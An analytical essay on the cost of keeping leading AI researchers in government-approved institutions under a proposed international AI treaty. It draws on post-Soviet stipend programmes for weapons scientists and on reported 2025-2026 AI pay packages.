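# What it would cost to keep top AI researchers in approved institutions

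## The question and a simple model of why a researcher stays

Most proposals for giving governments some control over advanced artificial intelligence start with the specialised chips on which companies train AI models. Under a few proposals, governments would also track the people who know how to build such systems and try to keep them in *sanctioned institutions*, meaning ones that a government has approved and can inspect. A sanctioned institution could be a state laboratory or a private firm that works under supervision.

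AI researchers, unlike chips, can resign. In 2025 some companies offered individual researchers packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which few public bodies could match. The cost of keeping such people in approved institutions depends on how much of that pay someone has to match, and on how much a researcher will give up for a mission, status or a country's security.

### Why oversee people rather than chips

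The usual case for starting with hardware is good. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them out of someone's hands. Officials can measure computing power and check the measurement, and a small number of firms dominate the key steps of chip production. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to control, because anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

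All of this depends on powerful AI continuing to need a lot of computing power. Sastry and colleagues list better algorithms among the limits of their approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that thinks building superhuman AI with present methods would probably cause human extinction. It cites a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to watch clusters of chips a third as large each year to keep covering models of the same ability.

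The draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and leave runs below 10^22 unsupervised. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about two years to perform 10^24 operations and about a week to perform 10^22. A threefold gain every year would close this hundredfold gap in a little over four years (3^4.2 is about 100). By then, a model that takes two years to train on these chips today would take a week.

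This trend does not mean that someone could build superintelligence in a garage by 2030. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they do not expect models of that size to be dangerous with current algorithms. The largest models use far more compute. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft mentions an estimate that about thirty models had used more than 10^25 operations by 2025. At the same rate, the compute needed to match a 10^25 run would take a little over six years to fall to 10^22. The trend is also an average over past years and could slow down. Still, a rule that covers only chips would work for only a limited time if research on algorithms continues as before.

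Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold on an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. Its inventors used about as much data and computing power as other people already had, as Sastry and colleagues note, so the scarce input was the idea.

In the extreme version of this scenario, a small team builds a superintelligence on very little hardware, in weeks or months. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes describes this as a scenario that people commonly discussed a decade or two ago, with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as its best-known advocate. One objection is that if a far more powerful approach to AI existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that people seldom overlook a huge improvement to a profitable technology for years,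 but he offers a few exceptions, including the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. The bat shows that such oversights happen, but it is weak evidence that people have overlooked a way to build superintelligence on very little hardware. The case for overseeing people holds even without the extreme scenario, as long as the necessary hardware becomes too common to monitor. Controls on chips would then catch less, and the people who know what to do with the chips would be the remaining scarce input.

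Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a list of research questions also from MIRI, accordingly call human expertise a critical node, and think it may matter most if control of computing power proves insufficient. They also note that AI systems may have made human experts largely obsolete by then, a caveat that deserves more weight than they give it. Paying people to stay away from a line of research achieves little if software can do the research without them. Oversight of people would then matter most between the time hardware gets too cheap to track and the time AI can replace the experts. Nobody knows how long that period would be, or whether there would be one.

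People are also a worse target than chips by most of the criteria that make chips attractive. Author lists and employment records show who the experts are, and there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them, by the draft treaty's estimate. But a government cannot take away what a person knows, and there is no unit for measuring it. A government also has to keep paying a researcher every year, at a rate that depends on what others would pay, whereas it can buy a chip once.

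### What the draft agreement asks of researchers

In the draft, which MIRI published in November 2025, the United States and China lead a coalition. Article VIII would restrict research into methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict decentralised training that escapes monitoring, better AI chips and better ways of making them. An international office would classify restricted work as "controlled", which could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited", which could not continue. The prohibition would also cover people who fund, supervise, teach or publish the work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

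Article IX of the draft covers enforcement aimed at individuals. Each country would have a domestic agency know the researchers who work near the forbidden areas, tell them what is prohibited, penalise those who break the rules, and give anyone who stumbled on a forbidden result a secure way to report it. Internationally, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China interview people who used to work on restricted topics, monitor their employment status and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. A parallel text, *Article IX* on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, would also monitor the researchers' whereabouts.

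Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends a milder form of oversight, in which AI companies vet staff according to risk and log the inputs and outputs of their internal models. An employee might barely notice this. Being interviewed by a foreign government about one's career is more intrusive, and a researcher who minds it will want more money to put up with it.

The draft also includes incentives, in its commentary but not in its articles. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could put researchers out of work. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects, as evidence that incentives can work alongside penalties. They also cite Operation Paperclip, the secret American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for controlling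 researchers by paying them well.

The draft leaves open how well researchers would be paid. The full text, including commentary and appendices, contains no salary, stipend or budget for them, though it gives a price for sixteen chips and suggests that governments might buy chips from their owners. The gap may be deliberate, since the draft leaves much of the detail to later annexes. It is still a large gap, because the science centre paid small stipends to people who had few good offers, and a leading AI researcher has many.

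### Retention, redirection and abstention

The price also depends on what the money is meant to achieve. *Retention* keeps a researcher doing the same kind of work under oversight, so someone who builds frontier models goes on building them in an institution that a government can inspect. An American national project would need retention. Barnett and Scher describe such a project as one possible future, in which the US government takes more and more control of domestic AI development. *Redirection* moves the researcher to different, permitted work, as the science centre did with its weapons scientists. *Abstention* pays the researcher to do no research at all.

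No approved institution could offer work that the draft treaty prohibits, so retention is impossible for researchers who specialise in it. The remaining options are redirection and abstention.

Abstention is probably the worst value, though it sounds simplest. If a government pays researchers to stay idle, they have free time and no colleagues around to notice anything odd. Redirected researchers at least spend their working day where an inspector can find them. This matters most for small projects, which Scher and colleagues admit would be hard to detect, since work on a new approach to AI might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware. But redirection also keeps researchers in practice, so they keep getting job offers.

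### The staying condition

A simple inequality puts these considerations on one scale. It has four terms:

- P, the *outside offer*, is the best yearly pay the researcher could get elsewhere.
- S, the *sanctioned pay*, is the yearly pay in the sanctioned institution.
- M, the *non-pay value*, is the yearly sum the researcher would give up for the mission, status, freedom or colleagues of the post. It is negative if secrecy or red tape outweigh these.
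- r, the *barrier*, is the share of the outside offer's value that legal or practical obstacles take away.

The researcher stays when

S + M ≥ (1 − r) × P

and the lowest pay that will do is therefore (1 − r) × P − M.

Suppose a researcher has an outside offer of $10 million a year. Obstacles to taking it, such as a long wait before the new job can start, remove a quarter of its value (r = 0.25), leaving $7.5 million. The researcher values the mission and the colleagues at $2 million a year (M = $2 million), so the institution has to pay $5.5 million. If the same post came with so much secrecy and paperwork that M fell to minus $1 million, the institution would have to pay $8.5 million.

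There are three ways to bring the bill down, and they do not behave alike.

Each dollar added to M lowers the necessary pay by a dollar. If the researcher in the example came to value the post at $4 million, the necessary pay would drop to $3.5 million. Evidence on how large M can get comes from researchers who turned down more money, from the staff of the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and from the scientists of the Manhattan Project. But M need not grow when the outside offer does. With P at $100 million, M back at $2 million a year and the other terms unchanged, the institution has to pay $73 million, so the mission reduces the pay only slightly.

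The saving from a higher r grows with the offer. Raising r by ten percentage points saves $1 million a year when P is $10 million and $10 million a year when P is $100 million. Non-compete clauses, paid leave between jobs and bans on leaving the country all raise r. Penalties do too, because the risk of a fine or prison term makes an illegal offer worth less. But people resent barriers. If a travel ban raises r by ten points but lowers M by $1 million, it saves nothing when P is $10 million.

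Lowering P, the outside offer, is the least discussed of the three options and may be the most powerful. Each $1 million off the outside offer saves $750,000 in the example, and an offer of $6 million would bring the necessary pay down to $2.5 million. P was low for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s and very high for the researchers who received AI companies' offers in 2025 and 2026. A treaty like MIRI's would lower P by design. If the United States and China both prohibited frontier research, the companies that now set the top price would have to stop bidding for it. Researchers could still earn the pay in permitted work, or whatever a country outside the treaty or a secret project might offer, and Scher and colleagues expect most to prefer a lawful job. So the treaty would create the need for payments but could also make them smaller. A country that acted alone would lower P much less,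 because companies abroad would keep bidding.

S is sometimes capped, as it is by federal pay limits in the United States. The condition then gives the minimum value the researcher must place on the post itself. If an agency can pay at most, say, $200,000, with P at $10 million and r at 0.25, that minimum is $7.3 million a year.

P is harder to measure when pay includes shares. Companies pay top researchers partly in shares that *vest*, or become the employee's own, in instalments over several years. An employee who leaves early usually loses whatever has not yet vested. A grant of $40 million that vests evenly over four years therefore adds $10 million a year to P, and someone who leaves after one year loses the remaining $30 million. A public institute that wants to hire that person has to take this loss into account. Where the sanctioned institution is itself a company, the shares that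 vest there each year count as part of S.

No one can observe M directly, but researchers' choices put bounds on it. A researcher who is free to leave but turns down $10 million a year to stay in a $1 million job must value the job itself, apart from its pay, at $9 million a year or more. If the researcher accepts the offer, $9 million is the upper bound instead. The refusals that make the news presumably come from people with unusually high M, so they are a poor guide to the average researcher.

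They are an even poorer guide to the most reluctant researcher, whom a programme with a single pay scale also has to satisfy. Suppose the programme needs two researchers with the same $10 million offer and the same barrier, one with M at $2 million and the other at minus $1 million. Paying each the minimum needed to keep them costs $14 million a year, while paying both the salary that the more reluctant one requires costs $17 million.

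The condition also covers only whether someone leaves. A researcher can draw the salary, enjoy working with their colleagues and still do prohibited work in the evenings, which is why the draft treaty has interviews and auditors as well as incentives.

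## Stipends for Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes that developed and produced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or the missiles to carry them. When the country collapsed in 1991, many of the scientists there lost their government work or took large pay cuts. Western governments feared that some of them would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea, so they paid large numbers of these scientists to do civilian research instead, at very little cost per person.

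Scientists' pay had fallen sharply. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer 2000) puts senior scientists' salaries in 1992 at less than $50 a month. A committee of the US National Academies that visited Russian institutes a few years later repeatedly heard that mid-level researchers earned $100 a month, and salaries often arrived months late. The director of the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St Petersburg, told the committee that its budget was worth about 5% of what it had been in 1991.

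The nuclear weapons centres fared no better. A memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, recounts how Vladimir Nechai, who ran Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself in 1996. His employees had gone more than five months without pay. *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov, 2001) reports a survey of five of the cities that housed the nuclear weapons industry. More than 62% of employees earned under $50 a month, and more than half of the experts had taken second jobs.

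### From proposal to payment

Germany proposed an international fund for these scientists in 1991. In November 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia signed an agreement to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The Russian parliament had to ratify it, and opponents there objected that diplomatic status would let the centre's staff spy without fear of punishment, and that the right to audit projects would open secret sites to foreigners. President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in October 1993, before it had ratified the agreement. The four parties used a temporary protocol to open the centre in March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet collapse. A second centre, in Kyiv, began funding projects in 1995.

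GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the best description of how the two centres worked. Scientists wrote a project proposal and sent it through their institute to their own government, which had to approve it and certify that the senior people named in it had weapons expertise. This gave Russia a veto. By 2001 four biological weapons institutes under its defence ministry had never submitted a project, so the donors could not reach anyone who worked there.

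The centre then passed the proposal to the donors, each of which chose what to fund with its own money. In Washington, officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year. They checked for conflicts with American policy, asked outside scientists whether the work had merit and looked for military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. They also recommended against projects in which fewer than half of the scientists were former senior weapons scientists. There was not enough money to fund every good proposal. For one meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals to the Moscow centre, found that 92 met its criteria and funded 31.

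After the centre's governing board approved a project, the scientists worked to an agreed plan and filled in timesheets, and their institute sent the centre financial and technical reports every quarter. The centre checked the financial reports, then paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. The institute received at most 10% of the project's cost for overheads such as heating and electricity.

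Paying scientists directly prevented institute directors, who had many other bills to pay, from spending the grants on something else. But the National Academies committee noted that a director could still move a grant holder's ordinary salary to colleagues to keep pay within the institute roughly equal. A $20 stipend might then raise the grant holder's income by less than $20.

Staff from the centre spent at least one day at the institute during each project. They interviewed scientists in private, compared timesheets with the accounts and looked at results. The State Department also had Pentagon auditors check a sample of its projects, and they did 84 audits in 1999 and 2000. Most of the problems were small. Officials in Kyiv told GAO that their worst case was a scientist who charged for days he spent in hospital and then repaid the money. At one Russian institute, some scientists could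 not show that they had done the work they charged for, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute fixed the problem.

### A full year for under $5,000

Senior weapons scientists received an average of $20 to $22, tax free, for each day they worked on a project. The average wage for all workers was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Both centres counted 220 days as a full working year, so a senior scientist working on projects full time would have received $4,400 to $4,840 a year, compared with $880 for 220 days at the average Russian wage.

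Few scientists worked on these projects full time. GAO counted 6,544 senior scientists on US-funded projects in 2000. Only 207 of them worked 200 days or more, and 3,156 worked 50 days or fewer. Three quarters worked 100 days or fewer, about four and a half months of work. If each scientist worked the midpoint of the range GAO reports, the average was about 70 days, so a typical senior scientist received roughly $1,400 to $1,500 from these projects that year.

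From 1994 to March 2001, all donors put $328.5 million into projects, or about $45 million a year. The United States provided $159.3 million of this, the European Union $104.6 million and Japan $37.1 million. The money also paid for junior scientists, technicians, equipment and travel to conferences. Running the two centres cost a further $6.3 million in 2001. By then about 21,000 senior scientists had worked on a project, so project spending came to roughly $15,600 for each of them over seven years.

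No one knew how many senior weapons scientists there were, but officials at the centres estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 had worked in the Soviet institutes at the time of the collapse. The roughly 6,500 who worked on US-funded projects in 2000 were between 9% and 22% of that total, although an unknown number of the original scientists had since retired, died or changed careers. The State Department thought that all donors together had reached about half of the senior scientists, but it had only anecdotal evidence.

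The programme was cheap partly because it paid for so little of the scientists' time. Paying 30,000 people the full-time rate would have cost at least $132 million a year in stipends alone, and paying 75,000 could have cost $363 million. These are still small sums for the governments involved, but they are three to eight times what the donors spent on the whole programme each year.

The centres also had no right to know what the scientists did on their other working days. Under the project agreements, scientists could keep working for their institutes, and in Russia this could include research on nuclear weapons. A physicist could spend 70 days on reactor safety and the other 150 on warheads without breaking any rule. Inspectors could see only the project's records and had to give the institute 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit.

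The donors could tolerate this because Russia already had nuclear weapons, and their main worry was that other countries would get them. A scientist who spent most of the year on Russian warheads was not working for Iran. A treaty that prohibited a line of research everywhere would also have to account for the other 150 days, either by paying researchers for the whole year or by finding another way to check what they did with the rest of it.

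### Why so little was enough

The outside offer in the staying condition was very low for most of these people. Their main alternative to the institute was work in the Russian economy of the 1990s, where former weapons specialists became traders and handymen. Schweitzer describes physicists in Moscow who were prepared to make a living repairing video recorders and car electronics. By comparison, $20 a day for research was a good wage.

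Scientists with other skills had better options abroad. Many leading Russian scientists left for top positions in the United States, Europe and elsewhere, while thousands of others gave up science (Dezhina and Graham 2002). Pronskikh (2026), in *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream*, argues that American universities and laboratories paid a premium in the early 1990s for expertise that the Soviet Union had developed in isolation. A stipend of a few thousand dollars would not have kept Grigory Margulis or Alexei Abrikosov in Russia. Margulis, a mathematician, left in 1990 and joined Yale's faculty the next year. Abrikosov, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics, went to Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago in 1991 and led its condensed-matter theory group from 1992.

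Pronskikh says that ordinary scientists benefited too, and that people of similar ability who arrived after about 2000 had much more modest careers. He admits that no register links émigré scientists to their later jobs, so he combines overall migration figures with individual cases. If he is right, the legal outside offer depended heavily on timing. It also depended on immigration law, because an American act of 1992 let former Soviet scientists immigrate without a job offer. This made leaving easier in the same years that other scientists were receiving American money to stay.

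Pronskikh finds the premium mainly in mathematics, physics, materials science and some branches of chemistry and applied mechanics. Some weapons scientists worked in these fields, but few legal employers wanted skill in making warheads or spraying bacteria. Eisner's opinion article *U.S. Could Benefit Greatly From Aiding Ex-Soviet Scientists* describes émigrés who had done classified military research and were still looking for research jobs after reaching the United States. Eisner was arguing for aid to these scientists, so he had a reason to pick hard cases. Schweitzer describes émigré scientists in general similarly. A few well-known researchers and their protégés did well, skilled programmers found work easily, and many of the others felt lucky to have any challenging job.

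The donors had to compete only with a small number of governments, most of them poor or under sanctions. They did not have to match legal job offers, because a bomb designer who moved to Illinois or left physics for business was no longer a worry. This probably held down the cost as much as the collapse in Russian pay did. A programme that has to keep people inside particular institutions must also compete with legitimate employers.

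The few governments that worried the donors could pay far more than the centres. According to Schweitzer, two American journalists reported in 1998 that Iranian officials were recruiting scientists from the former Soviet biological weapons programme at $5,000 a month. That is $60,000 a year, more than twelve times the full-time stipend. A scientist who earned $50 a month from their institute and worked full time on a centre project at the top average rate would have made about $5,440 a year by staying. If that scientist cared only about money, obstacles to taking the Iranian offer would have had to cut its value by about 91% to make staying worthwhile.

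So money alone cannot explain why the people who received such offers mostly stayed. They had strong reasons besides pay to stay, and leaving was difficult. Schweitzer mentions loyalty to Russia and to the institutes, fear of the harm their knowledge might cause, and little enthusiasm for moving to countries where biology was less advanced. He thought few scientists still at sensitive laboratories would respond to a foreign approach without official permission, and the security services guarded state secrets.

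The stipends were not high enough to keep everyone. About 4,000 Russian researchers were working abroad on contracts of more than three months in 1996, and Schweitzer guesses that several hundred of them were in countries that worried the West. He does not say how many, if any, were working on weapons.

### Evidence on who stayed

In 1992 newspapers predicted a mass exodus of weapons specialists from Russia, but it never happened. Stipends from the science centres explain little of this in the first few years. The centres paid no one before 1994, so something else kept weapons scientists in place at the start of the crisis. American funds supported only 114 senior scientists in 1994 and 333 in 1995, according to GAO, and the number did not pass 5,000 until 1998.

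The most direct evidence on the later years comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists by Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. Half of the scientists had received a Western grant. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reports that a fifth of those surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a talk Ball gave in December 2004, 12% of those with a Western grant were willing to work in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25% of those who had never applied for one or had applied and failed.

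The survey is weaker evidence than it looks for Ball's conclusion that the programmes work, though the conclusion may be true. The scientists were describing what they might do, and saying they would consider a job in Iran does not mean they would take one. Some who would have gone may also have hidden it. The nuclear ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people the donors worried about most. The State Department's science centre programme, one of the programmes under evaluation, funded the survey.

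The biggest problem is that the grants were not assigned at random. Scientists who win Western grants are probably better known and more likely to have friends abroad and speak English, so they might have had less interest in North Korea even without a grant. This explanation fits well with another result from the survey. According to the abstract of its conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, grants from Russian sources did not reduce willingness to work in these countries. If a shortage of money were the whole problem, Russian grants should have helped too, though perhaps they were too small. Western grants may also have worked by putting scientists in contact with foreign colleagues, which would make the grants a source of non-pay value as well as income.

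Even if the grants caused the whole difference of 13 percentage points, donors had to support about eight scientists to change the answer of one, and one recipient in eight was still willing to go. How much this matters depends on how many defectors a government can tolerate. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), by a committee that had visited Russia, judged the Moscow centre successful and modest in cost, but warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could do damage. Among thousands of scientists, a stipend that halves the number willing to go may still leave hundreds.

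Tikhonov was able to survey the nuclear cities, as well as three missile enterprises. In the nuclear cities, 14% of the experts wanted to work outside Russia, which could mean the United States as well as Iran. At the missile enterprises, 21% said they would work in another country's military complex. One respondent in the nuclear cities said, "What does it matter, the main thing is that I should be paid money". So the people Ball and Gerber could not interview were probably not much more reluctant to leave than those they interviewed.

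A study of a different programme comes closer to showing cause and effect. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would give $100 million to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. His foundation began with emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary at the time. To get the money out within months, it accepted applications from basic researchers who had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988. It automatically gave the grant to those who also met a few conditions, such as a low income, and more than 26,000 researchers received it.

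*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) used the rule as a natural experiment. Suppose two similar physicists in the same city each had two recent papers and one earlier paper, but the first physicist's earlier paper came out in 1988 and the second's in 1987. Only the first could get the $500 grant, because the 1987 paper was too old to count. By comparing scientists on either side of the cutoff, Ganguli could estimate the grant's effect without confusing it with the tendency of better scientists to win more grants.

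The estimated effects are large. Half of the scientists who just missed the cutoff were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and the grant raised this share by 40 percentage points. Taken literally, this estimate means Soros paid $1,250 for each additional scientist near the cutoff who was still doing research five to nine years later. Ganguli also estimates that the grant added 4.8 papers per scientist between 1994 and 2002, while those who just missed it published an average of 3.5. The journal version of *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) again finds that the grants kept people in science and more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff.

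The estimated effect on careers seems too large for one year's pay. Many eligible scientists never applied and some records did not match, so meeting the cutoff raised the chance of having a grant by only about 15 percentage points. The estimate therefore scales up a small difference between the two groups, probably about six points for staying in science, along with any error in it. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible. Ganguli suggests that the money may have helped scientists get through the worst period or led them to expect more funding.

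The regional differences are more useful for estimating what retention costs. Outside Moscow, the grant had a large effect on whether people stayed in science. In Moscow, where living costs were higher and scientists had more alternative jobs and sources of funding, it had no detectable effect. The same $500 had less effect where outside offers were better, as the staying condition would predict.

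The grant had no clear effect on emigration overall, but among Moscow scientists who stayed in research it cut emigration by 32 percentage points. Leaving was easier from Moscow, which had the embassies and the main international airport, so fewer scientists elsewhere may have had a realistic option to emigrate.

Soros also gave $1,000 to the research teams of about 2,000 of the most highly rated scientists. This grant seems to have helped the team leaders emigrate, probably because it kept them productive enough for foreign employers to want them. Paying people to keep doing good research can improve their outside offers, and this risk is greatest for the best researchers.

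The scientists Ganguli studied all did basic research that they could publish, so the results may not apply to weapons designers. The results do show that a small payment can have a lasting effect when people have few other options.

### The Energy Department's programme and Russia's exit

The US Department of Energy ran a parallel programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, from 1994. It topped up weapons scientists' salaries, often through the two science centres, and teamed the scientists with American companies, hoping to create permanent jobs. By April 2007 the department claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and created 2,790 private-sector jobs.

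Auditors found that many of the people on the payroll had never been weapons scientists. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined the payment records of 97 projects with 6,453 participants. Of the participants, 54% did not claim any weapons experience, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million that the projects paid out. About 15% of the participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union ended.

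Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that the auditors contacted said the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Institute directors had good reason to want this, since they had laboratories to run and bright young researchers were the most likely to emigrate. But this meant American money was helping to renew the staff of former weapons institutes, when the aim had been to give existing staff other work. Some American laboratory officials defended paying younger scientists on the grounds that older colleagues could pass weapons knowledge on to them, but that argument would justify supporting each new generation of scientists indefinitely.

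The department reviewed participants' backgrounds in as many as ten stages but still could not reliably verify them. Russia refused to provide the scientists' CVs, and three officials from American laboratories said that Russian law prohibited asking participants about their past. The department had to rely largely on what the scientists said about themselves and what their institutes and government were willing to certify, though the scientists, institutes and government all had a financial interest in the outcome.

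The many reviews also slowed payment. Scientists told GAO they regularly waited between three months and a year for money they had already earned. By September 2007 the programme had about $30 million in unspent funds, more than Congress had given it for that year.

The job figures were also unreliable. The department credited one Russian institute with 350 new jobs, but officials there told the auditors that only 160 people had found work, most of them part time. The department had not checked the figures it received from companies and institutes.

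By then Russia's economy had recovered. A senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency told GAO's auditors that the programme was no longer relevant, because the economy was strong and the scientists no longer posed a risk. He had an interest in saying so, but the State Department had reached a similar view of some institutes and was ending its support for those that could pay salaries regularly and attract other funding. The Energy Department was still running 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department thought could manage without help. The Energy Department rejected GAO's view that the programme needed to be reassessed, and it had begun to support scientists in Iraq and Libya.

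The stipends were meant as a stopgap. Schweitzer recalls that in the early 1990s almost everyone involved expected the crisis to last only a few years, so the donors funded projects for one or two years and assumed that Russian industry would then need the scientists. Cynics called this unsustainable bribery and predicted that many projects would end with their first grant. Many did, because most of the work was basic research that no company wanted to buy and the Russian state could not afford.

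In 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia to withdraw from the Moscow centre, and by 2015 the centre had moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan. The donors had little influence over his decision because the centre had always needed Russia's approval for every project in the country, and Russia had grown richer and no longer needed donors to pay its scientists $20 a day.

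## What companies paid top AI researchers in 2025 and 2026

The science centres could pay Soviet weapons scientists $20 a day because few legal employers wanted what they knew. But by 2025 several of the world's richest companies were competing to hire leading AI researchers, and P, the outside offer in the staying condition, reached tens of millions of dollars a year for a few people. Most of the figures for individuals come from anonymous sources, and Meta, which made the largest offers, disputes several of them.

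### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released its Llama 4 model to a lukewarm reception in 2025. In June of that year, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, formed a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to catch up with rivals. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he visited researchers at home to persuade them to join and sometimes brought home-made soup.

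The first big figure came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, responded by telling employees that $100 million was the total pay of some new hires, not a signing bonus, and that only a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, called reports of his own $100 million bonus "fake news".

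Altman and Bosworth both said Meta offered some people about $100 million, but they differed on how many people got such offers and how many years the money covered. Altman had a reason to make Meta look desperate, and Bosworth had a reason to play down the offers, since thousands of existing employees might ask for the same money.

Wired then reported packages of up to $300 million over four years. According to Calcalist's *Zuckerberg reportedly offers $300 million packages to lure OpenAI staff*, some of these paid more than $100 million in the first year and guaranteed access to the latest AI hardware. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the reports were false. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that none of the ten people who had left OpenAI for Meta by then had an offer of $300 million, so the figure is at most the upper limit of what a few leaders were offered.

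The best-known individual case is Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had dropped out of the University of Washington, worked at a nonprofit AI institute in Seattle and helped found a startup. Zuckerberg phoned him in the summer of 2025, and Meta offered him about $125 million in shares and cash over four years, according to a New York Times story that also ran in The Star as *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). The deal eventually doubled to $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first year, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg*.

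Ruoming Pang ran the team that built Apple's AI models. Meta hired him for more than $200 million over several years, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Apple did not try to match the offer, because it paid none of its leaders that much except its chief executive, Tim Cook. Other major hires for Meta's new team got similar packages, according to Bloomberg's report as carried by The Japan Times. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, placed Pang's package somewhere in the middle of Meta's top offers.

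The largest reported offer is also the least reliable. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Shah explained for Reuters that the package would have reached that value only with top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* reported that Tulloch declined the offer, then joined Meta a few months later, in October 2025, on terms that are not public. Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* reported that he resigned in September 2026. If his final package ran for six years, he left before most of it could have vested on any ordinary schedule. The $1.5 billion is therefore a poor guide to P,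 even for Tulloch.

### What a package contains

Salary is the smallest part of these packages. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) lists a top base salary of $440,000 for research engineers at Meta. The new hires also got a signing bonus, and most of the rest came in Meta shares. Some offers included money to replace shares the researcher would lose by leaving their employer.

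The shares came with conditions. According to a summary of Bloomberg's account by TipRanks, a stock-market data site, much of the money depended on researchers meeting performance targets and staying for years, and they would not receive some of it if they left early or the shares did badly. Some grants took longer than the usual four years to vest, though Calcalist reported that others vested immediately.

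Deitke's $250 million over four years averages $62.5 million a year. But if Meta pays $100 million of it in the first year, $50 million a year remains for the other three. A rival or public institute that approaches him after the first year then has to compete with $50 million a year, not $62.5 million.

The real gain can be even lower. Suppose a researcher gives up $40 million of unvested shares to accept a $250 million package, and $50 million of the package depends on targets they have an even chance of meeting. The package is worth $225 million on average, which is $185 million more than the shares they gave up. Over four years, that is about $46 million a year, roughly a quarter less than the headline figure. The researcher could also gain more than the headline figure if the new employer's shares rise enough.

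By the same arithmetic, Pang's package was worth at least $50 million a year if "several years" meant four, and at least $33 million if it meant six. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the highest-paid researchers earn more than $30 million a year. A range of $30 million to $60 million a year seems reasonable for P at the very top, though nobody outside the companies has seen the contracts.

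### What everyone else earned

Few researchers had offers like these. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta made seven-to-nine-figure offers to dozens of researchers, a range that runs from $1 million to just under $1 billion. The cost of a programme to keep hundreds or thousands of researchers depends much more on what those without such offers earn.

OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million in shares in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fortune (2026) repeated. That comes to about $6 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts this compensation at 46% of the company's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% across 18 technology companies.

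OpenAI pays salaries on top of share awards. American employers must tell the government the base salary of any foreign worker they hire on an H-1B visa. According to the news site Dagens, these filings show that OpenAI paid research scientists $245,000 to $685,000 and research engineers $210,000 to $460,000. A research scientist with an average share award would therefore have made between about $1.7 million and $2.2 million in 2025, before any bonus.

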